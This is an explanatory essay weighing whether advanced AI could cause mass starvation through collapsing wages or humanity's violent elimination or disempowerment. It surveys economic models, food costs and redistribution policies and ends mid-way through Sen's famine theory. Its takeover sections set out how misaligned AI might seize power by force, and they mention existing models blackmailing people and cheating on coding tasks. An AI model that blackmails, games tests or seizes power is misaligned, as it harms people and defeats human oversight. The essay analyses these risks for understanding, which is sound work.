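# Would advanced AI lead to mass starvation or the violent elimination of humans?

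## The question and the terms it uses

People fear that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause mass death in two ways. In the first, machines take over the work that people are now paid to do, wages disappear, and people who own nothing starve because they cannot buy food, even if it is plentiful. In the second, AI systems, or a small group of people who control them, kill everyone else, either to free up land and energy for machines or to stop people from switching the machines off.

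Some writers think advanced AI would lead to neither mass starvation nor the violent elimination of humans. The abundance argument is that machines that do all the work would raise output so much that people would live comfortably without wages. The settlement argument is that AI systems whose goals differ from ours would still prefer a deal with people to a violent conflict, because conflict is destructive. The first argument is about starvation and the second is about violence, and either could be wrong even if the other is right.

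### Mass death, extinction and disempowerment

People use the phrase "eliminating humanity" for several different outcomes of AI. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes between them: extinction, in which no human remains alive; irreversible collapse of civilisation, in which people survive but can never rebuild; and permanent disempowerment, in which people lose their influence over how society is run and have no realistic way to regain it. Mass death does not by itself amount to any of these. A famine or war that killed four billion people would be the worst event in history, but about as many people would survive it.

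A claim of extinction therefore needs much more support than a claim of disaster. People are spread across the world, some depend little on power grids or world trade, and some would adapt, so anyone predicting extinction has to explain what would kill the last survivors. Disempowerment need not involve any deaths. Sienicki and Sienicki allow for a large, healthy and prosperous population that has permanently lost influence over its future.

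This is why evidence for one outcome does not by itself support the others. If an economist shows that wages can fall below the price of food, that is relevant to mass death among people with no other income, but it does not support a prediction of extinction, since the owners of the machines would still have food. If an AI system breaks out of the closed environment in which its developers test it, that is relevant to whether people can keep control of AI, but it does not show whether an escaped system would kill anyone. One outcome can still contribute to another. For example, disempowerment could make mass death more likely because a population without political influence has fewer ways to stop a famine, but that step needs its own argument.

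Sienicki and Sienicki put the point in terms of probability. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe that AI helps to cause, let E be any of the permanent outcomes (extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment), and let Q be the chance of avoiding all of them once C has happened. Then:

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q) + P(E without C)

They give no estimates. As an invented example, if C has a 10 percent chance and Q is 95 percent, the catastrophe route adds half a percentage point to P(E). Two people who agree on the chance of a disaster can still differ a hundredfold on the chance of extinction if they disagree about what survivors could do afterwards. The last term covers a slow loss of influence without a disaster, so evidence about disasters does little to help estimate it.

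### Full automation, AGI, superintelligence and misalignment

Full automation means that machines can do every economically useful task at least as well and as cheaply as people. Cost matters because a robot that nurses as well as a person but costs five times as much would not put nurses out of work.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a looser and usually weaker term. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, defines it in its Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* presents this definition alongside the company's newest results. AGI in this sense could arrive without a general collapse of wages, because the systems need to outperform humans only at "most" work, which leaves some that people could still do for pay, and because the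 definition doesn't include what the systems would cost to use.

Superintelligence is a higher bar. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is the best-known statement of the fear of extinction, describe it as AI "smarter than any living human, smarter than humanity collectively", as quoted in a hostile review by Internet of Bugs, *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, the researcher Katja Grace (2022) uses a more modest definition, in which a "superhuman" system is somewhat more capable than the most capable human. The difference matters when considering whether AI could defeat humanity by force. One system that just met Grace's definition would be far from outmatching eight billion people, though a million copies of it might be able to.

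A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would not accept. The essay *What would power-seeking, misaligned AGI actually do?* uses the word more broadly, for any divergence between an AGI's goals and those of the people who create it. By that definition, most employees are misaligned with their employers, without terrible results. An AI that faithfully obeys a dictator is aligned with the dictator, though everyone else may have good reason to fear it. Takeover is a narrower term than misalignment and means that AI systems seize effectively all power without human consent.

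### How far AI had come by late 2026

By late 2026 AI was still well short of full automation, although the best systems could do a good deal of computer work unattended. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 72.6 percent on a test of operating a computer and 41.4 percent on a test of automating multi-step workflows, according to Business Standard. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures them by how long a skilled person would need for the software tasks they can complete. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that this measure rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an error range from 5 to 66 hours. Those figures are for a 50 percent success rate on well-defined tasks with answers that are easy to check. Models do much worse on real work. From data that OpenAI and Google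 published about their own internal use, Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that models reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the best figure at that success rate on METR's tasks was 4 hours. Progress has nevertheless sped up. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, was improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI's help with the research, but thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Human researchers still directed the work,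 according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* All these measurements concern work at a computer, and full automation would also have to cover farming, building and nursing.

### The abundance argument

The plainest version of the abundance argument comes from Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*. Reduced to its premises, with the subject of each in brackets, it runs:

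1. Full automation makes wages collapse, possibly below subsistence, the pay that just covers food and other necessities. (Economics)
2. Output rises at least tenfold, because machines go on producing what workers used to produce and their owners can add machines much faster than a human population grows. (Economics)
3. People also live on investments, rent and state payments, and in so rich a world even a small holding of capital pays for a comfortable life. (Economics)
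4. Governments tax the new wealth and support those who own nothing. (Human politics)

Barnett and colleagues conclude from these premises that most people would live far better than today's prosperous classes without working at all. They calculate that if American output rose tenfold and tax revenue grew at the same rate, the state could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult over $150,000 a year. They rely on history to support the political premise. Public social spending in developed countries has risen from less than 10 percent of national income in the early 20th century to between 15 and 35 percent, and the rich have not managed to abolish progressive taxation.

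Barnett and colleagues make a large concession in accepting the collapse of wages. They also accept that people who own almost nothing when full automation arrives might "perhaps even starve". They call the risk quite small "at least for citizens of high-income democracies", but most of the world's people are not citizens of such countries. For everyone else, the essay relies on the general pattern that countries spend more on welfare as they grow richer. This is some evidence, but it comes from a period when governments needed their citizens' work.

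The essay's argument also depends on an unstated premise that the machines do what people want. Barnett and colleagues compare humanity after full automation to the citizens of Qatar, who make up about 6 percent of the country's workforce and draw minimum pensions of more than $5,700 a month while migrants do most of the work. Qatari citizens can live this way because their state decides who may enter, work and stay. The comparison holds for humanity only if people control their machines about as firmly as Qatar controls its migrant workers, and that depends on the AIs' goals.

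### The settlement argument

Matthew Barnett's answer is that people could do well even if AI systems had quite different goals. He has defended this view in public exchanges, and one of them, with the writer Wei Dai, partly inspired the paper *Will AI and humanity go to war?*. His case comes to this:

1. An AI system with goals of its own wants resources to pursue them and weighs the costs of getting them. It has no taste for conflict as such. (AI goals)
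2. Fighting wastes resources and might fail, so some division exists that both sides prefer to a fight. (Economics)
3. A capable AI system can grow rich lawfully, by selling its work and buying what it wants. (Economics)
4. Courts, contracts and property rights survive the arrival of AI, so each side can rely on the other to keep a deal. People live on their capital and on state support. (Human politics, and AI goals as well, since the AI systems would have to go on wanting those institutions)

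Barnett adds that competition among many AI systems would make it hard for any one of them to seize everything, though he does not claim that peace is certain. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* starts from the same bargaining model of war but is more pessimistic about the fourth premise, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and neither side may be able to commit to a deal that it will later be strong enough to break.

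Thompson (2025) takes a more formal approach, modeling a misaligned superintelligence that cares only about acquiring things and asking when it would stop short of taking everything. If people can flee to a rival AI, competition restrains each AI. If a single AI rules and nobody can flee, it gains more by taxing a productive population every year than by ruining it. If the AI has no long-term stake, people can still withhold what they have yet to produce, which gives it a reason to trade on credit rather than steal.

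All of these mechanisms seem to depend on people producing something the AI wants. This fits badly with the abundance argument, which assumes that machines can do everything people do at least as cheaply. Anyone who holds both arguments has to rely on Barnett's version, which rests mainly on the losses a fight would cause. That version doesn't settle how large a share people would get, because a deal can be better than a war for both sides and still leave people with very little.

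The abundance argument comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that builds simulated workplaces in which AI models learn to do jobs, so they have a stake in its being right. *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives the company's purpose as enabling "the full automation of the economy" and sizes the market by the world's wage bill, around $60 trillion a year. *Life after work* ends by inviting software engineers to apply for a job. This stake is a reason to look for support from people who would not profit from the conclusion, though it doesn't make any premise false. Such support is especially important for the political premise, where the evidence is a historical trend that full automation might break.

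### The opposing case

The opposing case has no single author. In the same form it runs:

1. Full automation takes away most people's wages. (Economics)
2. Governments and owners who no longer need people's work or taxes have less reason to listen to them, and people lose the political influence with which they could have demanded a share. (Human politics)
3. AI systems capable of running the economy pursue goals that conflict with ours. (AI goals)
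4. These systems become strong enough to take what they want, whether quickly or by slowly accumulating power. (Superior force, which depends on capabilities and weapons more than on economics, politics or goals)

The conclusion is that people starve, die by violence, or live on without any say. The list contains two arguments. The first is that people who lose their wages and influence could starve, even if every machine obeyed its owner perfectly. The second is that AI systems with superior force, whose goals conflict with those of humans, could kill people even if everybody still had a job or generous welfare support. Answering one argument therefore does not answer the other. The two dangers can also combine, since people who have already lost their money and influence are in a poor position to resist.

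Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil fully accept the premise about wages, so the disagreement is mostly about politics and AI goals. Grace breaks the usual argument about goals into three steps to find the gaps in it. The first step is that superhuman systems would probably be goal-directed, meaning that they would steer events towards particular results. The second is that those results would probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. The third is that such systems would be capable of taking control of the future from people. One gap is that a system might plan a supermarket chain's strategy very well without being inclined to control anything beyond that, in which case its goal would threaten no one.

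Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that AI systems trained by anything like present methods would end up with alien preferences and would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing them. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply that the book supports this with parables instead of evidence, and that the bad behaviour it cites from existing models, such as blackmail and cheating on coding tasks, looks human rather than alien. Their reply somewhat weakens the claim that AI goals must be alien. It is less reassuring about whether people would survive, because humans with ordinary motives have often killed or dispossessed people who could not defend themselves.

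## How wages could fall below the cost of food

Both the abundance argument and the opposing case begin with a collapse in wages, although two centuries of automation have so far raised them. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research institute Epoch AI, Barnett (2025) makes the most explicit argument for the collapse. He argues that earlier machines took over particular tasks, so workers could move to others. By "AGI" he means technology that can replace people in every task, including physical tasks and any new ones that come up, so workers would have no other tasks to move to.

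### The production function

Barnett starts from a standard formula that relates an economy's output to its inputs:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is output, L is labour, and K is capital such as factories, roads and tools. W is land, or any other essential input that investment cannot increase. A is the level of technology, so a higher A means more output from the same inputs. The exponents measure how strongly output responds to each input. If a is 0.6, 1 percent more labour yields about 0.6 percent more output. Barnett assumes that the exponents add up to 1, so that doubling every input doubles output. He justifies this by arguing that an exact copy of the Earth, with the same workers, tools and land, would produce as much as the original.

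In a competitive market, employers pay a worker what one more worker would add to output, which economists call the marginal product of labour. In this formula it is:

wage = a × Y / L

The wage is therefore a constant fraction of output per unit of labour, and it falls whenever labour grows faster than output. AGI adds to L, because a machine that can replace a worker in every task is in effect another worker. If L and K double but land stays the same, output less than doubles, so the wage falls. Something similar happened for thousands of years before the Industrial Revolution, when populations grew faster than farming methods improved and wages kept returning to subsistence.

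Barnett's argument is about AI that no longer needs a human operator. While AI still needs one, it is reasonable to count it as a machine in K, where more of it would raise wages. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) makes the same distinction in its model, where AI complements human work while it remains a tool and becomes a substitute once it can do every essential task alone.

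### A worked example

Suppose a = 0.6, b = 0.3 and c = 0.1. Each machine counts as the number of workers it could replace, and the labour supply, including machines, grows 100-fold while the number of human workers stays the same. Capital grows 10-fold, and land and technology don't change. Output then rises by a factor of 100^0.6 × 10^0.3, or about 32. The wage is proportional to output divided by labour, so it falls to about 32 percent of its old level. Labour as a whole still earns 60 percent of output, but people are now 1 percent of the labour supply, so human workers earn 0.6 percent of output.

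The result depends heavily on what else grows:

| Labour | Capital | Land | Technology | Output | Wage, as share of old level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 100 | × 10 | × 1 | × 1 | × 32 | 32% |
| × 100 | × 100 | × 1 | × 1 | × 63 | 63% |
| × 100 | × 100 | × 100 | × 1 | × 100 | 100% |
| × 100 | × 10 | × 1 | × 3.2 | × 100 | 100% |

Most of the fall comes from capital growing more slowly than labour. If capital kept pace, fixed land alone would cut the wage by just over a third. Better technology could reverse the whole fall if A rose about 3.2-fold, which would take 116 years at 1 percent a year or 12 years at 10 percent. Human workers would then be as well off as before, but they would earn only 0.6 percent of output because the economy would be 100 times larger.

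### From a lower wage to a wage below subsistence

A fall in wages to 32 percent of their original level would not by itself leave most workers in rich countries unable to afford food. Someone earning $40,000 a year would still earn about $12,600. The same fall could be deadly in a poor country, where a worker earning $3 a day would be left with 95 cents. A second round of the same growth would cut the wage to 10 percent of its original level, and a fourth would cut it to 1 percent.

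The likelihood of such repeated falls depends on which input is scarce. Barnett expects capital to lag because computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would require enormous planning and slow permitting. But he calls this simple version of the argument "imprecise and potentially misleading", because AGIs could also build infrastructure and do research, so capital and technology would grow along with labour.

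That leaves land as the lasting constraint, though a weak one in the example. With c at 0.1 and technology constant, labour and capital would both have to grow ten-billion-fold before the wage fell to a tenth of its starting level. The formula may understate the effect, because it keeps land's share of income at 10 percent however scarce land becomes. If machines and capital are poor substitutes for land, land's share rises as they become plentiful, and wages fall much sooner.

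Barnett's long-run case also depends on technology ceasing to improve. He points out that productivity growth of 1 percent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Productivity growth must therefore end eventually, and then adding more machines to the same land would push wages down. This is a good argument that wages cannot rise forever, but it has little bearing on this century, since Barnett thinks technology is still far from its physical limits.

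When people do all the work, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die, labour becomes scarcer and pay recovers. Machines remove this limit because their owners can use them to replace the workers who die. The lowest wage that can last is then the cost of running a machine, which Barnett equates with the cost of its energy. He expects this to be less than the cost of keeping a person alive. Even if its hardware were no more energy-efficient than a brain, a machine that never tired or lost concentration would do more work with the same energy.

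### Comparative advantage

Economists often answer such worries with the principle of comparative advantage, by which two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can write 20 reports or give 10 haircuts, while a person can write 1 report or give 2 haircuts. In the time it takes to give one haircut, the machine could write two reports, but the person could write only half of one. Both sides therefore gain if the person cuts hair and the machine writes reports.

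The machine's price limits the person's wage. Nobody will pay a person more for two haircuts than a machine would charge, and the machine needs only a fifth of an hour for them. If an hour of machine time costs $5, a person who takes an hour to give two haircuts can earn at most $1 an hour. If the machine's price falls to 50 cents an hour, the person's limit falls to 10 cents, although the comparative advantage hasn't changed. As a commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* wrote, "Comparative advantage alone doesn’t mean you get to eat". Even the trade is certain to happen only if hiring and supervising the person costs less than the gain.

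The principle is more helpful if machine time stays scarce. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* bases its optimism on this scarcity, since people are limited by time and AI by computing power. If other valuable uses of machines raised the rent to $500 an hour, the barber in the example could earn up to $100 an hour. Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, is probably the best-known defender of the optimistic reading. When he republished the piece two years later, he stressed that he had called such jobs possible and had not promised them. Barnett would reply that owners can build more machines until the rent falls towards the running cost. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about how quickly the supply of machines can grow and how cheap they can become.

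### Working horses

Horses are the standard example of workers whose labour became worth less than their food. Tabarrok (2025) writes in *What About The Horses?* that they were one of the most common responses to his claim that AGI would not make human labour worthless. A reader of *What about the horses* observed that horses did well for a while after steam trains arrived because their labour became more productive. Tractors and motor vehicles then improved until they could replace horses in nearly every kind of production. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, the American horse population had fallen 70 percent from its peak by 1950 and 85 percent by 1960. Horses could presumably still do some jobs relatively well in 1950, but for most farmers that work was no longer worth the feed and pasture.

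Machines can raise the value of labour for a long time, but this can end once they become general substitutes for it. There is no clear sign yet of this happening to human workers. Garicano (2025) called the data mixed in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, though payroll records showed early-career employment falling in jobs more exposed to AI.

The analogy with horses fails in at least two ways. Horses owned nothing, and their owners decided whether they ate and bred, so the fall in their numbers is not an example of free workers starving on low pay. People can own land, shares and houses, and live on the income. They can also vote, and can insist on human judges or priests even when a machine would do the job as well. A person with no property or political influence is much closer to the horse's position.

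### Conditions under which wages rise

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the transition as a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. It divides work into small tasks of differing complexity, and machines can do every task below a rising threshold. The tasks depend on each other, so plenty of one cannot make up for a lack of another. Workers benefit at first, because more capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but they lose this advantage when too few tasks are left for them. Labour stays scarce as long as K/L > f/(1 − f), where K is capital, L is labour and f is the share of tasks that machines can do. With ten times as much capital as labour, labour stops being scarce when f reaches 10/11, or about 91 percent. Wages start falling before that. In one illustration with strongly dependent tasks, they rise until machines can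 do about 80 percent of tasks, and then drop by about 85 percent.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios:

| Scenario | What machines can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Each year, 1% of the tasks that still need people | Rise roughly with output, which grows 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Every task after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | Every task after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
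| Bout of automation | A large share of tasks quickly, but never all | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

"Collapse" here means that the wage falls to the return on an equivalent unit of capital, which is 0.5 in the model's units. The starting values imply an initial wage of about 1.4, so workers keep a little over a third of their original pay. The wage then stagnates while output grows by 18 percent a year. These simulations therefore support the claim that full automation could cut wages sharply, but they do not show wages falling below the cost of food in a rich country.

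Korinek and Suh extend their model in two ways that have opposite effects on wages. When they add a fixed input such as land or minerals, with a 10 percent share of output, wages peak after about 10 years and then decline, even in the business-as-usual scenario. When they let machines automate research, technology improves fast enough to raise wages again after a collapse. They expect both effects to occur in reality but do not model them together, so we cannot tell from their results how long the higher wages would last. They also find that a government could keep wages growing by holding back automation, but the economy would eventually produce only a tiny fraction of what it could have.

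Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, is more optimistic about the level of wages. He assumes that a finite amount of compute can replace a person in any task, and that the supply of compute grows without limit. People still earn something, because compute used to replace them is unavailable for other work, but their pay can't exceed the value of that compute. As compute grows, labour's share of income approaches zero, but Restrepo shows that total wages do not fall below their pre-AGI level.

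The proof supposes that a representative 1 percent of workers withdrew into a zone without AGI and worked as before. They would earn the old average wage there. If the average wage outside were lower, moving workers into the zone would increase total output, and a competitive economy would already have moved them. The average wage outside therefore cannot be lower. This argument holds only if compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AGI would also need farmland, and would have to outbid machine industry for it. Restrepo and Barnett can reach different conclusions without either making a mathematical error, because only Barnett includes a fixed input.

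Restrepo acknowledges this limitation but adds that even with scarce land, the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would rise, and that people own those inputs as well as their labour. People do own them as a group, but a landless worker could lose wages without receiving any rent. Some workers could also lose income while the total rises, and Restrepo expects wages to drop suddenly if the pace of automation depends on new AI capabilities rather than the supply of compute.

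In their published response, *Discussion*, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) doubt that workers would benefit. Restrepo compares full automation with an economy with no automation, and they see no guarantee that workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation. They also question whether output would keep scaling with compute and labour while materials such as rare earth minerals stay scarce. However, they expect the transition to be slow. They cite an estimate that, for tasks computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year.

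Other economists reject the premise that machines could take over all essential work. In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), human labour remains necessary even with unlimited compute if there is at least one essential physical task that no machine can do. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), the bottleneck is checking what machines produce and taking responsibility for it. If either paper is right, some people would keep some bargaining power, and their number would depend on how much of that work there was.

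### Very cheap goods

Many people find it hard to imagine wages below subsistence when machines make everything cheaply. They reason that if goods cost almost nothing, even a tiny wage should buy enough to live on, and that companies could hardly sell so much to customers who earned nothing.

The first part of this objection depends on whether food gets cheaper as fast as labour does. Suppose a loaf of bread costs $2, of which $1.50 pays for work and 50 cents for the use of land, and that a worker earns $20 an hour. An hour's pay buys ten loaves. If machines cut the price of all work 100-fold but land costs the same, the loaf costs 51.5 cents and the worker earns 20 cents an hour. Bread is much cheaper, but an hour's pay buys less than half a loaf. If new farming methods also cut the land cost 100-fold, the worker can buy ten loaves again. The danger is greatest if machine industry bids up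 the price of farmland, because food then gets more expensive while wages fall.

The owners of machines can buy goods for themselves and order more machines. In Korinek and Suh's scenarios with full automation, their formula implies that about 56 percent of output eventually goes into replacing and adding capital. An economy could therefore keep growing without selling much to workers, although someone would still have to want what it produced.

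### Barnett's odds

Barnett puts the chance that wages crash below subsistence at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. He presents both figures as guesses, and his formula cannot produce them because it contains no dates. The 20-year figure accounts for the possibility that AGI doesn't arrive by then, so his odds given AGI must be higher. He thinks this figure may seem low because he expects technological progress to support wages for a while. He also allows for laws that protect human workers, customers who prefer dealing with people, and reluctance to trust machines with management and government.

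The odds apply only to wages. "I am not arguing that humans will starve to death after AGI", Barnett writes, because people could live on investments, welfare payments and charity. But he adds that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or violent revolution, and then be unable to live on their wages.

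## Whether a rich economy would feed people who have no wages

People without wages can live on investments, welfare payments and charity only if the economy produces enough to pay for everyone's food and they have some claim on what it produces. Simple arithmetic shows that a fully automated economy could pay for the food, but it is much harder to say who would have a claim.

### The cost of feeding everyone

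The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Bank regularly estimate the cost of a healthy diet. They price the cheapest local foods that would give a typical person 2,330 kilocalories a day and meet dietary guidelines (Our World in Data, *Daily cost of a healthy diet*, 2025). The World Bank's *Can income keep up with the rising cost of a healthy diet?* gives the latest world average as $4.28 a day for 2025, or about $1,560 a year. These are purchasing power parity (PPP) dollars, which adjust for price differences between countries.

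A healthy diet for all 8.2 billion people on Earth would cost $12.9 trillion a year. That is about 6 percent of world output in 2025, which the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) puts at $210.3 trillion in PPP dollars.

Bare survival costs less than a healthy diet. According to UNICEF's *The State of Food Security and Nutrition in the World 2026* (2026), starchy staples provide half the calories in a healthy diet for about a sixth of the cost. Getting all the calories from staples would therefore cost around $1.43 a day. People who ate only staples would be badly nourished but would have enough energy to stay alive.

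| What the money buys | Cost per year | Share of 2025 output | Share of tenfold output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A healthy diet for everyone | $12.9 trillion | 6.1% | 0.6% |
| A healthy diet for the 2.7 billion people who cannot afford one | $4.2 trillion | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| Enough calories from staples for everyone | $4.3 trillion | 2.0% | 0.2% |

These figures assume that food prices stay the same, but they might rise. If governments bought everyone a healthy diet tomorrow, fruit and vegetables would become more expensive. Machine industry could also compete with farms for land. But food prices could rise a long way before the world as a whole was unable to pay. UNICEF reports that 70 to 75 percent of the price of food covers what happens after it leaves the farm, such as processing and transport, and machines could do that work more cheaply. If they cut those costs by nine tenths while the cost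 of farming rose tenfold, food would cost almost three times as much as it does now. A healthy diet for everyone would still take less than 2 percent of world output if that output had also grown tenfold.

The middle row of the table is less encouraging. The world could already use 2 percent of its output to pay for a healthy diet for the 2.7 billion people who lack one, but it doesn't do so. More output would not automatically solve the problem, since the world already produces enough to pay for their diets.

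### Whether $150,000 per adult is realistic

Barnett and colleagues envisage paying every American adult over $150,000 a year, which depends on tax revenue growing tenfold along with output. At today's prices, that much revenue would cover the payments. Federal revenue was $5.40 trillion in the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, according to WAM's *US fiscal 2026 budget deficit rises to $1.99 trillion* (2026), so a tenfold increase would bring it to $54 trillion. Paying $150,000 to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost $40.5 trillion, or three quarters of that. The remaining $13.5 trillion would be well above the $7.40 trillion that the federal government spent in total in 2026.

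It does assume that the government would spend most of its revenue on these payments. Barnett and colleagues describe them as an extension of Social Security, the public pension programme. Social Security cost nearly $1.7 trillion in 2026, according to UA.News' *US budget deficit reaches nearly $2 trillion in fiscal 2026*. If that budget grew tenfold and covered every adult, each would receive about $63,000 a year.

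A bigger problem is that full automation would destroy much of the present tax base. The US Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026) shows that individual income and payroll taxes brought in 85 percent of federal revenue in the first seven months of the fiscal year. Employers withhold most of this money from people's pay. Corporate tax raised only $381 billion in the whole year, about 7 percent of the total. If wages collapse, the government will have to move most of the tax burden from work to capital for revenue to keep up with output.

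Suppose that taxes on individuals disappeared and only the corporate tax remained. If its revenue grew tenfold along with output, the government could pay each adult about $14,000 a year. Profits would probably grow faster than output, because owners would also keep what they used to pay in wages. If capital's share of income rose from 40 to 100 percent, profits would grow 25-fold, and if corporate tax revenue kept pace, the payment could be about $35,000. These estimates leave out the income tax that people already pay on dividends and capital gains, which would allow larger payments. But the payments could also be smaller, because American companies can immediately deduct much of their spending on new equipment. Owners who put nearly all their earnings into more machines could report very little taxable profit.

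Even $14,000 would be about nine times the world average cost of a healthy diet, though people also have to pay for housing and other necessities. So the $150,000 claim could be badly wrong without anyone in the United States having to starve. It is a political question whether a government would introduce the necessary taxes and whether voters could keep the payments once nobody needed their work.

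### Where income would come from

Growiec and colleagues offer a useful way to keep track of who could buy what. In their model, the total income that a country's people have to spend is:

Income = (1 − t_K)(1 − f_K) × rK + (1 − t_H) × wH + (1 − t_A)(1 − f_A) × pA + T

Here K is physical capital, including computers and robots, and r is what a unit of it earns. H is human work and w is its wage. A is the supply of AI services and p is their price. Each t is a tax rate, and each f is the fraction of the capital or AI that foreigners own, whose earnings leave the country. T is what the state pays out to everyone.

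The same terms describe an individual's income. As w falls towards zero, a person is left with T and the income from any capital or AI they own. Someone who owns neither has only T, and if T is zero, they depend on charity.

Growiec and colleagues expect income from AI services to become unimportant as well. Software can run on any suitable machine, so once AI can do every essential task, hardware is the scarce input. AI companies might earn a very large share of output for a while, but in the long run nearly all income goes to the owners of physical capital.

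The loss of wages would remove the main reason why income is spread as widely as it is. Nearly everyone can do some work, and there is a limit to how much one person can do, but there is no such limit on how much capital one person can own. Growiec and colleagues quote American figures from Trammell and Patel (2025) that measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if a single person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for shares in public companies. For comparison, it would be 0.9 if a tenth of the population owned all the shares in equal amounts.

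Barnett and colleagues reply that even a small holding would be enough in such a rich world. Their argument is reasonable for food alone, because about $31,000 of capital earning 5 percent a year would pay for a healthy diet indefinitely. If asset values rose tenfold along with output, $3,100 held at the start of the rise would be enough. But a family's savings might be in its home, which provides shelter but no cash, or in a company that AI drives out of business. People whose wages fell early might also have to sell their assets to buy food before most of the gains arrived.

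### Basic income and shared capital

Growiec and colleagues compare several ways of distributing the income from machines. A universal basic income would pay everyone the same unconditional amount, T in the formula. Universal basic capital would give everyone part ownership of capital, for example through a public fund that held part of every large company. They favour either universal basic capital or a basic income financed by taxes on capital, because nearly all income would come from capital.

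Taxes on other things would bring in less, or would stop working as AI advanced. A tax on wages would raise almost nothing. Growiec and colleagues think a consumption tax could do well during the transition, but might fail later if AI systems used much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption. They also doubt the long-run value of a token tax, a charge on each unit of text or other data that an AI model processes, because they expect AI software to earn a shrinking share of income.

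Shared capital has some practical advantages over a tax-funded income. Its payments grow automatically with the capital stock, whereas a fixed basic income would fall further behind, and owners would have a reason to lobby against raising it. A high capital tax also gives owners a reason to hide their wealth or move it abroad. But people must not be able to sell their shares in the fund, or those who fell into debt would lose them and ownership would become concentrated again.

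Growiec and colleagues judge these policies by how much they reduce inequality, a more demanding standard than preventing starvation. For example, they point out that taxes on land and other natural resources may do too little for inequality, because resources earn less than 5 percent of all income. But if world output grew tenfold and resources earned 4 percent of it, they would earn $84 trillion a year, more than six times the cost of a healthy diet for everyone. A basic income that never rose would leave people further and further behind the owners of machines, but they could still eat as long as it covered the price of food.

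The remaining worry is that help would come too late, because no country has permanently adopted a universal basic income. In Korinek and Suh's fastest scenario, wages collapse after about three years, and people without savings would need help within weeks. The Industrial Revolution is a warning against relying on markets to spread the gains quickly. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) note in *Position* that British real wages stagnated from about 1790 to 1830 while output per worker rose rapidly. Those workers were still earning wages, so a similar delay would be more dangerous for people who have none.

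### People and countries without capital

The fractions f_K and f_A in the income formula matter most for poor countries. If foreigners owned all the machines and AI in a country and human work had lost its value, its people would earn nothing. The government would have no domestic income to tax, so T would have to come from taxes on foreign companies or from foreign aid.

Many countries could end up close to this position. Irwin and colleagues note that a handful of rich countries have most of the advanced chips and nearly all the leading AI companies, so those countries would decide how to tax them. Partly for this reason, the researchers favour a token tax. Governments would collect it where people use the AI, so a country could tax AI that runs on computers abroad. But a country whose people earn nothing would not buy much AI, and the companies that sell it could threaten to leave. Those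 companies' home governments might also object.

Redistribution within rich countries would not reach people elsewhere unless voters in those rich countries chose to include them. Growiec and colleagues suggest that a world without human work would need a globally administered basic income, and no such system exists. Capital owners could also move their wealth from countries that taxed it heavily to neighbours that did not.

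Feeding people who have no wages would cost little relative to a rich world's income. In Sub-Saharan Africa, 954 million people could not afford a healthy diet in 2025, according to the World Bank. Paying for their whole diet would cost about $1.5 trillion a year. Foreign aid from the main donor governments came to about $210 billion in 2024, according to the OECD. If output grew tenfold and donors gave the same share of it as they do now, aid would be enough to feed all of these people. But most aid pays for things other than food, and several of the largest donors cut their aid budgets in 2025 even though their economies were growing.

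### Why people starve where there is food

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen explained in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) how people can starve even when a country has enough food. His theory is about a person's entitlement, meaning the food they can command through what they own, earn, trade or receive. It works like this:

1. Everyone has an endowment, such as land, savings, animals and their own ability to work.
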